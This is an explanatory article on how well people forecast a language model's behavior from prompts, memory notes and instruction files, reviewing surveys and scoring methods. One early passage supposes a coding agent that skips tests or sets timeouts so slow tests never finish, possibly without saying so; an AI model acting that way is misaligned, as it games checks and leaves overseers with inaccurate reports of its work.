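# How well people predict a language model's behavior from the text they give it

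## What does it mean to predict a model's behavior from a text?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and continues it. It computes a probability for every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The software around it draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces answers to questions, computer programs and plans of action. People mostly try to get the behavior they want from a model by writing text that asks a question, describes a role or sets rules. Anyone can read these texts, but researchers have only recently begun to measure how well readers can predict what the model will do with them.

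### How different texts become one context

A prompt is the text a person gives a model to get a response. Most products put other text around it. A system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions (a bank might write "Do not give investment advice") and comes before anything the user types. Users seldom see it. Agents are language models that act in several steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. They often also load an instruction file, which is a plain-text file in the project's folder, when they start work. One common format is AGENTS.md, which over 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its official page, *AGENTS.md*. The sample file there includes the line "Add or update tests for the code you change, even if nobody asked."

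A memory entry is text that the software saves from earlier sessions and can show the model later. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes these notes for itself as it works. The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file at the start of every session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. ChatGPT's memory is harder to inspect. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system selects which remembered details are relevant to each response, the summary users can view may omit some remembered details, and the list of sources below an answer may be incomplete.

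All of these texts go into the context, which is everything the model receives as input when it produces its next output. (Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it in nearly the same way, as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model.) Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. Before the model produces its first token, the software joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the instruction file, the memory notes and the one-line request into a single sequence. It then adds every file the agent opens and every error message the agent gets back to the end of that sequence.

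Markers in the sequence label each part with the role it came from. OpenAI (2024) listed five roles: OpenAI, the developer, the user, the model and the tools. The role matters when instructions conflict, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which should apply. But the labels only loosely match a text's origin. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* (2026) explains that Claude Code delivers its instruction file as a user message right after the system prompt, so a rule that a team agreed on months ago has the same label as a question that one member has just typed.

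The other way to change what a model does is to change its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to any context. New training changes the model for every later context, but nobody can open the weights and find a sentence that states the new lesson. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes what a model stores in its weights as opaque to inspection, attribution and deletion. Claude Code's memory notes, by contrast, are plain files that the user can read, edit or delete at any time.

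A reader can see the text, but the rule that turns it into behavior is in the model's weights, so the same sentence can lead two models to behave differently. Ordinary software settings are more dependable. If a setting blocks a command, the program refuses the command whatever the model outputs, so a person who knows the setting knows the result. Instruction files and notes do not have this force. Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the model will follow them strictly.

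### Understanding a text and forecasting its effect

Suppose an agent saves the memory entry "The user dislikes long test runs" after a session in which the user stopped a forty-minute test run and complained about it. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program still works, and on a large project the full set can take half an hour or more. Some weeks later, an overseer comes across the entry. The overseer is the person, or the model acting for a person, who inspects the agent's text and decides whether to keep, change or delete it.

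The overseer can understand the sentence, and learn from the old session that the user did not want to sit and wait, without knowing what the agent will do with the sentence in its context. The agent might run only the tests that concern the file it has changed, which is probably what the user would like. It might run the full set in the background, or set a time limit so short that the slow tests never finish. It might hand over the code without running any tests, and might or might not mention this. Or it might carry on exactly as before, because the project's instruction file requires a full test run before every change goes in. Each of these is compatible with the sentence and with the user's complaint, and the agent may well do different ones on different days.

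The overseer has therefore understood the words and what their author wanted, but hasn't predicted their effect. Understanding the words takes a command of English, and knowing what the author wanted takes some knowledge of the situation in which the text was written. Predicting the effect means stating before the run, with a probability, what the model will do. For that, the overseer needs to know something about one particular set of weights in one particular context, and the sentence doesn't contain that knowledge, however closely one reads it. The agent may also act on the entry without mentioning it. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored preference can silently determine the default settings an agent uses when it calls a tool.

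People who write instruction files face the same gap. Kearns (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, warns that a file can be full of accurate information and still do little to improve an agent's work. He advises asking of each instruction whether knowing it would change what the agent does. That is the right question, but answering it requires predicting the agent's behavior, which a writer can't do just by checking that every line is true.

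Forecasting can also succeed without understanding. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) worked with models that write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. They trained a copy of such a model to forecast the original's behavior from the prompt, reasoning and answer of a single run. The training didn't require the copy to make sense of this record as English, only to learn which patterns go with which behavior. On both forecasting tasks, the trained copy did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two far more capable models that read the same records as ordinary prose. The experiment didn't test people, but its results make it hard to argue that whoever understands a text best will also forecast best.

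### What a study can ask people to predict

Studies in this field ask for four different predictions, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The most common prediction is whether the model will be right, for example whether an agent's repair of a date bug will work. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people whether a model would answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. The paper calls the rule people use to revise their belief the human generalization function.

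Predicting which answer the model will give is harder than predicting whether it will be right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a person who is sure the model will fail still has to pick among three wrong answers. In the coding case, this would mean predicting what the faulty repair looks like, which a reviewer needs to know to catch it.

A study can also show people two prompts and ask which does better, which tests only whether they rank the prompts correctly. Someone who expects success rates of 90% and 80% ranks them correctly even if the true rates are 50% and 40%, so a person can do well on this task and still be badly wrong about how often either prompt succeeds.

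Finally, a person can predict how adding a text changes the model's behavior, by comparing a context with the same context plus that text. The overseer has to make this prediction to decide whether to delete the entry on test runs. Knowing that the agent's repairs work 70% of the time may settle whether to use the agent, but it doesn't help with that decision about the entry.

### The effect of a text as a difference between two rates

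Because the software draws each token by chance, the same context can lead to different outputs. With an agent the differences grow, because the contents of whichever file it happens to open first become part of the context for everything that follows. So the question "Will the agent skip the tests?" has no fixed answer before the run, but a person can be right or wrong about the share of runs in which the agent skips them. The answer in *AGENTS.md* to whether an agent will automatically run the testing commands listed in a file is "Yes—if you list them." That may serve as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't include a rate, and a team that relies on the tests would care whether the agent runs them 99% or 91% of the time.

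The effect of a text is then the difference between two such rates:

effect = (rate of the behavior with the text) − (rate of the behavior in otherwise identical runs without it)

Suppose the agent skips tests in 4% of runs without the entry about long test runs and in 9% of runs with it. The entry then raises the rate of skipping by 5 percentage points. Running the same task with and without one piece of text to measure its effect is called an ablation. Levy and colleagues ran a model ten times on a full prompt and ten times on the prompt with one part removed. They recorded how far the removal lowered the rate of the original answer, on a scale where 1 means that removing the part always changes the answer. They kept only prompts on which the model had given that answer in at least 70% of the original runs, so that its ordinary variation would be less likely to be mistaken for an effect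 of the missing part.

An effect in this sense is specific to one behavior, one model and one set of tasks, so a question about an entry's effect is incomplete unless it specifies all three. The same entry might raise the rate of skipped tests by 5 points, leave code quality unchanged, and have no effect on tasks that involve only documentation.

A single run also cannot show the entry's effect. With the entry in place, the agent still runs the tests in 91 runs out of 100. In about four of the other nine, it would have skipped them even without the entry (assuming that the entry never makes the agent run tests it would otherwise have skipped). An overseer who sees the agent skip its tests once therefore cannot tell whether the entry was the cause. Ten runs are not much better, because the measured rate then moves in steps of 10 points, twice the size of the effect.

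### How to score a forecast

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right. A person who predicts "the agent will run the tests" every time, without reading anything, is right in 91% of the runs with the entry and 96% of the runs without it. Accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with the accuracy of a simple rule like this one, called a baseline.

Vafa and colleagues provide an example, although they predicted people's behavior, not a model's. They trained programs to predict when a person would change their mind about a model after seeing one of its answers. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect forecaster gets 1. Their best program reached 0.81. A baseline that ignored the wording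 of both questions and used only whether the model had answered the earlier one correctly reached 0.60. The fair measure of what the wording added is therefore the gain from 0.60 to 0.81, not the gain over guessing.

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so someone who averages above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

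The Brier score suits behavior that varies from run to run, because it rewards people for stating the true rate. If the behavior occurs at rate q and the forecast is p, the average score over many runs works out to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the rate. A person who rounds 9% down to "it won't happen" gets a slightly worse score on average than one who forecasts 9%, even though "it won't happen" is right 91 times in 100.

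For rare behavior, however, the score barely separates good forecasts from poor ones. In the example of the invented entry, an overseer who knows its effect forecasts 9% and scores 0.0819 on average, while one who ignores it and forecasts the old rate of 4% scores 0.0844. Both look excellent beside 0.25, and a study would need an enormous number of runs to detect the gap between them. A study of effects does better to ask people to predict the change itself and compare their answer with the measured difference. The baseline is then a forecast of no change, which in this example is off by 5 points. An overseer who is alarmed by the entry and predicts a rise of 30 points is off by 25, which is worse than the baseline.

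## How do people judge what a model can do from a few of its answers?

Most users of a language model try it on a question or two and decide from the answers what else to trust it with, rather than measuring its success rate over many runs. The rule they use to decide this is called the human generalization function, and the main data on it comes from the survey by Vafa and colleagues.

### Belief before and after one answer

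Respondents estimated the probability that a model would answer a question correctly, once before and once after they saw its answer to a different question. The change in belief is the difference between the two estimates. The survey named no particular model, so respondents could rely only on their general idea of language models and this one answer.

The 16,347 questions covered 79 tasks from two collections that researchers use to test models. MMLU supplied 57 subjects, including mathematics, literature and law, and BIG-Bench Hard supplied 22 kinds of puzzle meant to be difficult for models. Respondents from Prolific, a website for paid surveys, judged 15 pairs each, and the full data set holds 18,972 judgments.

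In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people's estimate of the chance that the model would answer the second question correctly didn't change after they saw its answer to the first. The two questions in a random pair usually have little to do with each other. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom doesn't show anything about a model's arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore call the function sparse. To avoid collecting thousands of judgments in which beliefs didn't change, they ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small text model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its ranking. The data are good evidence about which pairs of questions change people's beliefs, but because the survey favored those pairs, they are poor evidence about how often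 a single answer changes a belief in ordinary use.

BERT reached an AUC of 0.81 on a final set of 492 pairs, compared with 0.60 for the simplest baseline and 0.69 for one that also uses whether the two questions belong to the same task. Part of what BERT learned is therefore that people generalize within a subject, and the rest comes from the wording of the questions.

People also seem to react more to failure than to success. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 0.46 chance that people would change their belief after the model answered the earlier question wrongly, and 0.32 after it answered correctly. Nobody was surveyed on those pairs, but the predictions follow a pattern in the survey answers. One respondent explained a change of mind with "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." In one of the random pairs, a correct answer to a basic question about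 color hardly affects the predicted belief about a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer makes a change much more likely, which would be reasonable if the answers came from a student.

### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use an example to show what can go wrong. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. Model B is at least as good as model A on every question. A user who tries model A sees that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. If the user sees model B solve a multivariable problem, they conclude that it can do mathematics and give it all their questions, including the single-variable calculus it fails at.

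With 30 questions of each kind, model A gets 30 out of 30 right and model B gets 60 out of 90. Model B is the better model, but its average answer is worse because the user chose its questions based on a false belief. Model B still gives 30 more right answers than model A, along with 30 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the user does equally well with either model. Model B is the worse choice only if wrong answers do more harm than that.

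A short proof in the paper extends the example to any two models, as long as the better one fails at something and the weaker one succeeds at something. If users give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the weaker model does better. The proof shows that this reversal is possible, but not whether real users choose tasks that badly.

### Putting a price on mistakes

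To find out, Vafa and colleagues scored people's beliefs against the answers of eight models. The score for one question is

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and b is the probability a person gives to a correct answer after seeing one earlier answer. A right answer adds b to the total. A wrong answer adds α(1 − b), where the weight α reflects how serious mistakes are. Each α suits a user who gives the model a task only when b is at least α/(1 + α). For a threshold of 50%, α is 1. For a threshold of 99%, α is 99, so one wrong answer counts as much as 99 right ones. Dividing the total by the highest possible total keeps it between 0 and 1.

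Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 questions right, and the user gives it a 0.8 chance of being right each time. At α = 1, where a mistake counts as much as a correct answer, the total is 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 out of a possible 10, or 0.68. At α = 99, where a mistake counts 99 times as much, it is 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 99 × 0.2 = 46 out of a possible 206, or 0.22. A weaker model that gets 4 of 10 right, with a user who gives it a 0.5 chance each time, scores 0.50 at both levels. The stronger model therefore scores higher at α = 1 but much lower at α = 99, even though the user's belief in it was exactly right on average.

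The survey results follow the same pattern, with much smaller differences. Alpaca 7B is a small model with seven billion weights, Llama-2 70B is ten times as large, and GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

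GPT-4 scores best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so people rely on them too much when mistakes have serious consequences.

The numbers don't fully support that claim. The gap at 99% between GPT-4 and Alpaca is 0.013, and the estimate rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. If GPT-4 got 100 of those questions wrong, and beliefs about them had a standard deviation of 15 points (both figures are assumptions), chance alone would typically move its score by about 0.015. Giving every model the same questions removes some of this noise, but the paper's table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much. Still, the three largest models have the three lowest scores at 99%, which noise alone would rarely produce. A second scoring rule, weighted cross-entropy, also puts GPT-4 last at 99%. However, it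 uses the same estimated beliefs, so it is not independent evidence, and at 95% it still puts GPT-4 first.

The beliefs are also estimates, because nobody asked people about these 500 pairs. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict whether a belief would change, then filled in the new belief from survey averages for right and wrong answers. BERT's input included the two questions and whether the earlier answer was correct, but not the wording of that answer. A real user reads the answer, and may well trust a fluent wrong one or notice that a right one came from a muddled argument.

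With α at 99, right answers barely count, and the score comes close to the average doubt people had about the questions the model got wrong. A score near 0.38, which both GPT-4 and Alpaca received, means that people put the chance of a right answer on those questions at a little over 60% on average. A user with a 99% threshold wouldn't hand over a task at 60%. The 50% column has a different weakness, which is that a better model can get a better score without people having learned anything about it. Someone who believed 62% about every question, whatever the model, would score 0.57 on a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.48 on one that is right 40% of the time, which is about the range in the table. The safest reading is that people were about as confident in GPT-4 on the questions it failed as they were in much weaker models on theirs, so its greater capability didn't make its failures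 easier to foresee. That is a problem for a cautious user, but it doesn't show that better models do worse.

The survey contains cases of misplaced confidence. After seeing Llama-2 70B work out an economics problem about saving, respondents became more confident that it would answer a plain arithmetic question correctly, but it got that question wrong. The model also correctly identified where one player ended up in a puzzle about a soccer team, then failed a nearly identical puzzle about her teammate.

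### Forecasts about people and forecasts about models

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller survey, on high school chemistry and logic puzzles, to check whether people are bad at this kind of inference regardless of who gives the answers. Some answers came from people and some from models, and respondents didn't know which. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right or wrong, their prediction was correct more often if a person had given the answer. For models, the link between confidence and correctness was much less clear.

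The design's main strength is that respondents didn't know whether a person or a model was answering, so the difference must come mainly from the answers. People have a rule for judging ability from a few answers that works on other people but doesn't fit models well. The survey was small, with 585 pairs of questions, and only 15 people supplied the human answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

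### Projecting human difficulty onto models

What does the rule consist of? Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume a task that is hard for a person is also hard for a model. They call this human projection and write it as a mixture:

perceived difficulty for the model = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the model

At λ = 0 a person correctly judges how hard each question is for the model, and at λ = 1 the person judges difficulty entirely by human standards. The other half of their theory concerns how a person learns from success and failure. A strong pupil might get 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 70% and 10%. The weak pupil is then six times as likely to fail an easy question (30% against 5%), but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 40%). An easy failure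 is thus much stronger evidence of low ability than a hard failure, and a hard success is stronger evidence of high ability than an easy one. Teachers often rely on this inference, but it misleads when the answers come from a model and "easy" means easy for people.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, to adults and, in August 2023, to ChatGPT 3.5. They measured each question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The model got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its errors were unrelated to difficulty, and it missed about a fifth of even the easiest questions.

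One group (222 people) then predicted whether a random person had answered each question correctly, and another (911 people) made the same prediction for ChatGPT, with small payments for accuracy. For every 10 points of extra difficulty, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.6 points for a person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate predictions for ChatGPT would not have fallen at all. Participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on questions people find easy and underestimated it on questions people find hard.

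People expect ChatGPT's performance to fall less steeply with difficulty than other people's, at least partly because they generally think machines are better at mathematics than people are. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, beliefs about people fell with difficulty at nearly the same rate (3.5 points per 10) as beliefs about ChatGPT did. So the gentler slope for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto it.

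The same pattern held when participants saw one more answer from ChatGPT. After a success, they raised their estimate for a different, hard question by about 1.6 points more for every 10 points of difficulty in the question it had solved. Difficulty mattered less after a failure, when they lowered their estimate by about 0.8 points less for every 10 points of difficulty in the question it had missed.

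Such mistaken beliefs can survive a lot of experience. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions to hand a mathematics question either to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. People did better on the easy questions (78% against 66%), and the AI did much better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the right policy was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described as an active helper, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything and 55% found the right split. When the experiment presented it as a black box, 15% gave it everything and 73% found the split. Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted this all-or-nothing tendency, reasoning that someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity and sees the AI win on hard questions will infer that it must win on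 easy ones too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a related result from before most people had used a chatbot for long: participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after they had seen evidence against it.

The similarity of a model's mistakes to human ones affects people's judgments much as difficulty does. Dreyfuss and Raux took real conversations from Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions, and picked pairs of useless answers to the same question. One answer in each pair was a mistake a reasonable person might make, and the other was not. In their example, someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install it or a discussion of baby food brands. Parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but participants' belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% more after the less humanlike mistakes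 than after the more humanlike ones. After the less humanlike mistakes, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after the more humanlike ones. Dewey's answers are mostly very useful, so people put off by the odd mistakes were giving up a good tool.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), on the use of models as stand-ins for survey participants, warns that when models' answers resemble people's, researchers too can come to expect models to generalize as people do. One of its examples is "potemkin understanding", in which a model correctly defines a concept such as metaphor but can't pick out the metaphors in a set of texts.

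### When human difficulty is a good guide

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including additions of up to 100 digits, anagrams of up to 20 letters, and science questions from elementary to graduate level. They rated each item by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. In contrast to ChatGPT's flat record on TIMSS, success fell as human difficulty rose for almost every model and task, and the correlations were high. Much of the disagreement is probably because school mathematics questions vary less in difficulty than these tasks, which range, for example, from two-digit to 90-digit sums.

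Projection is a reasonable first guess, but people go wrong when they rely on it to be certain that a model will get easy questions right. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty low enough that a model never fails, and found almost none. Once they corrected for lucky guesses, no LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest items of any task. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on medium and hard items, but not clearly better on easy ones. Users couldn't make up for this by checking the output, because participants accepted wrong answers often enough that only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams counted as safe. Newer models had also largely stopped declining to answer, which led to more wrong answers that looked plausible.

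Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering or use outside tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024. They call these examples anecdotal, and hand-picked failures can't show how often the faults occur. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) provides better evidence. It removed faulty and ambiguous questions from simple tests that models had supposedly mastered. Many apparent errors disappeared with those questions, but almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every test.

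Models can fail word puzzles that most people solve and solve ones that people miss. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 83% of human solvers found the word "loll", but models missed it 98% of the time. The models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the two comparisons used somewhat different measures. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which used Dutch word puzzles, most models were more accurate on items that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, went from 18% on items that all three human judgments missed to 47% on items that all three got right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger system, solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three had missed, and researchers who reviewed those items by hand found no single cause. People who judged the model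 by what they found difficult themselves would have expected it to fail nearly all of those items.

### Do easy failures really cost a model more trust?

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey of Vafa and colleagues with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test of projection is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), and its results were not what the researchers expected. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for a correct diagram. The price was set at random, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth to them.

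More failures lowered the bids, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it is better at ruling out a large effect than a small one. In a separate questionnaire, however, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be fell slightly more after failures on simple diagrams.

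In the mathematics experiment, participants revised their beliefs after seeing one answer. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, they saw ten results in order of difficulty, then a summary that included the percentage of errors, so the pattern of failures was easy to learn even when it was unlike a person's. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a strange pattern as long as they can see it clearly, just as they trust a calculator even though it is nothing like a person. Ordinary chatbot use is closer to the mathematics experiment, since users don't see a chatbot's mistakes sorted by difficulty.

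Bids also fell by only 6 cents when the number of observed failures rose from one in ten to five in ten. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the observed rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have lowered their maximum bid by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Some of the participants' caution may have come from doubts about their own prompting, because they had to write the prompts in the bidding phase.

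### What people hear about a model before they use it

Every judgment described so far began with some belief about the model, formed before the person saw any answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed that belief. Each of their 162 participants worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. They first read a page giving the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page was accurate. Another third read about a better model than the one they would use (for example, GPT-5 when they would use GPT-3.5), and the rest read about a worse one. Everyone then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message for a job application, and inventing funny phrases to fit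 sets of letters.

Before typing anything, people who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who expected a worse one rated theirs at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close. A step up in the model's actual tier raised the quality score of people's work by 0.44 standard deviations, while a step up in the described tier raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. With 54 people in each group, the study can't rule out a small effect of the description on quality, though it is clearly smaller than the effect of the model.

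People's opinions changed during the session mostly because of how it had felt. Ratings rose when the model had met or beaten expectations and when people felt more able to work with it. The quality of what they had produced predicted almost none of the change. This suggests that a few hours of use may not correct a wrong first impression, at least on tasks where people can't easily check the result. However, the quality scores came from GPT-5, which agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. This agreement was weak (a correlation of about 0.3), and noisy scores make any link with opinions harder to find.

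The description also changed how people worked. On the letter task, those who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages, mostly direct commands, and their final phrases were closer to the model's own wording. Those who expected a weak model wrote longer messages and worked out the phrases with it. The difference was largest on this task, which could be because the task was open-ended or because it always came last, after people had gained experience in the session.

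Morabito and colleagues argue that the result also applies to public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, and that these votes partly measure expectations. But their participants rated a single model whose supposed name they knew. Voters who compare two answers without seeing any names have no description to react to, unless they can recognize a model from its style, and the study does not establish how often that happens.

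## Can people predict which answer a model will give?

Researchers who ask people to predict a model's answer, and not just whether it will be right, mostly use yes/no questions. They also help people, usually by showing them the model's answer to a related question and its explanation of that answer.

### One question, step by step

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork, which includes bacon. The researchers then wrote a changed version of the question, called a counterfactual: is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? Someone who has read the explanation will predict another yes, since the same reason applies. To check that prediction, the researchers asked GPT-4 the changed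 question, and it answered no.

Counterfactual simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's answer to a changed question after seeing its answer to the original question, with or without the model's explanation. The sandwich explanation was factually correct but did badly on this test.

Chen and colleagues measured the precision of explanations, which is how often the model gave the answer its explanation implied for a changed question. They excluded questions for which annotators judged that the explanation implied no answer. On yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues call this low. The explanations were still informative, because precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made the model argue for the answer it had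 rejected. However, the study had no group that predicted without an explanation, so we can't tell how well people would have predicted from the model's first answer alone.

### Twenty-eight people and a robot

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people's predictions with and without the model's explanations. The 28 volunteers were university students, and 18 of them described themselves as very familiar with language models. The study used 50 starter questions with seven changed questions each. In the first phase, participants saw a starter question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4) and a changed question. In the second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation. Each time, they had to predict whether the robot would answer the changed question yes or no, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and write down their reasons. The instructions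 stressed that they should predict the robot's answer, even if they thought it was wrong, and not give their own.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

The overall gain is small, but it differs widely between types of changed question. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote one set of new questions, and Hong and Roth made the other four by editing the starter question in a particular way.

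| Changed question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A condition reversed by an "if" clause (presupposition flip) | 36% | 40% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| A key word replaced, such as "car" by "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Facts added, such as that the animal in question is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
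| A quantity word replaced, such as "all birds" by "some birds" | 82% | 84% |

People predicted well when an edit left most of the question unchanged. On the presupposition flips, they were right less than half the time in both phases. Random guessing would get 36 or fewer out of 100 right about once in 300 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 100 judgments covered only 50 different starter questions, but people still seem to have done worse than chance on these flips.

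One of the flips shows that an explanation may not help, because it can list several reasons without showing which of them the answer depends on. The starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The robot answered no, explaining that Oscars and pins have different shapes and weights, that Oscars are awards for acting, and that the game would damage them. The changed question asked about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. A reader who thinks the shapes and weights decided the first answer will now predict yes, and one who thinks the other reasons did will predict no.

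The study's guidelines may have made prediction harder by listing "opposite conditions → opposite answer" among the typical patterns participants could use. GPT-4 wrote the flips so that the correct answer would change, but the models' own answers changed only about 53% of the time over the full set of questions. A participant who correctly reasoned that the answer should change would often have mispredicted the model's answer.

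More surprisingly, people did no better than chance on the follow-up questions GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 was prompted to write questions whose answers it could confidently guess from the robot's first answer, so these should have been the easy ones.

### More confidence, little more accuracy

According to the abstract, explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both model judges and people, by an amount that depends on the type of question and the judge. People's accuracy rose on five types of question, stayed the same on one and fell on another. Their overall gain of two points is about 14 more correct guesses out of 700. Two independent sets of 700 guesses would typically differ by 2.6 points by chance. The noise in this comparison is probably smaller because the same participants answered the same questions twice, but a gain this size is still weak evidence that explanations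 help people. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample is too small to detect small effects reliably.

Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Confidence rose by about two thirds of the gap between its initial level and the top of the scale, while accuracy rose by only a twentieth of the gap between its initial level and perfect prediction. With explanations, participants rated themselves between "confident" and "very confident" on average, but got more than a third of their guesses wrong. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing each question a second time, since no group saw the questions twice without an explanation. The reported confidence is also an average, so participants may still have been surer of their right guesses than of their wrong ones.

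Participants' written reasons give some idea of how this happened. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that clearly applied to the changed question. For example, a participant who read that programs provide free or reduced-price school lunches to eligible American students could apply that to a question about who is guaranteed a lunch. Sometimes the explanation only confirmed what the participant had already guessed, which was a reason to be more confident but couldn't improve a guess that was already right. And sometimes a plausible detail led people away from a correct guess. One participant noticed that the robot had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but doesn't help people predict the next answer.

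Chen and colleagues had already found that people can't tell how useful an explanation is from how plausible it seems. People rated explanations on whether the facts were right and the reasoning coherent, and their ratings had a correlation of at most about 0.02 with precision. The raters agreed with one another at about 0.38, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the lack of correlation. Training a model to produce explanations that people approve of therefore may not make its behavior easier to predict.

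### Repeating the first answer

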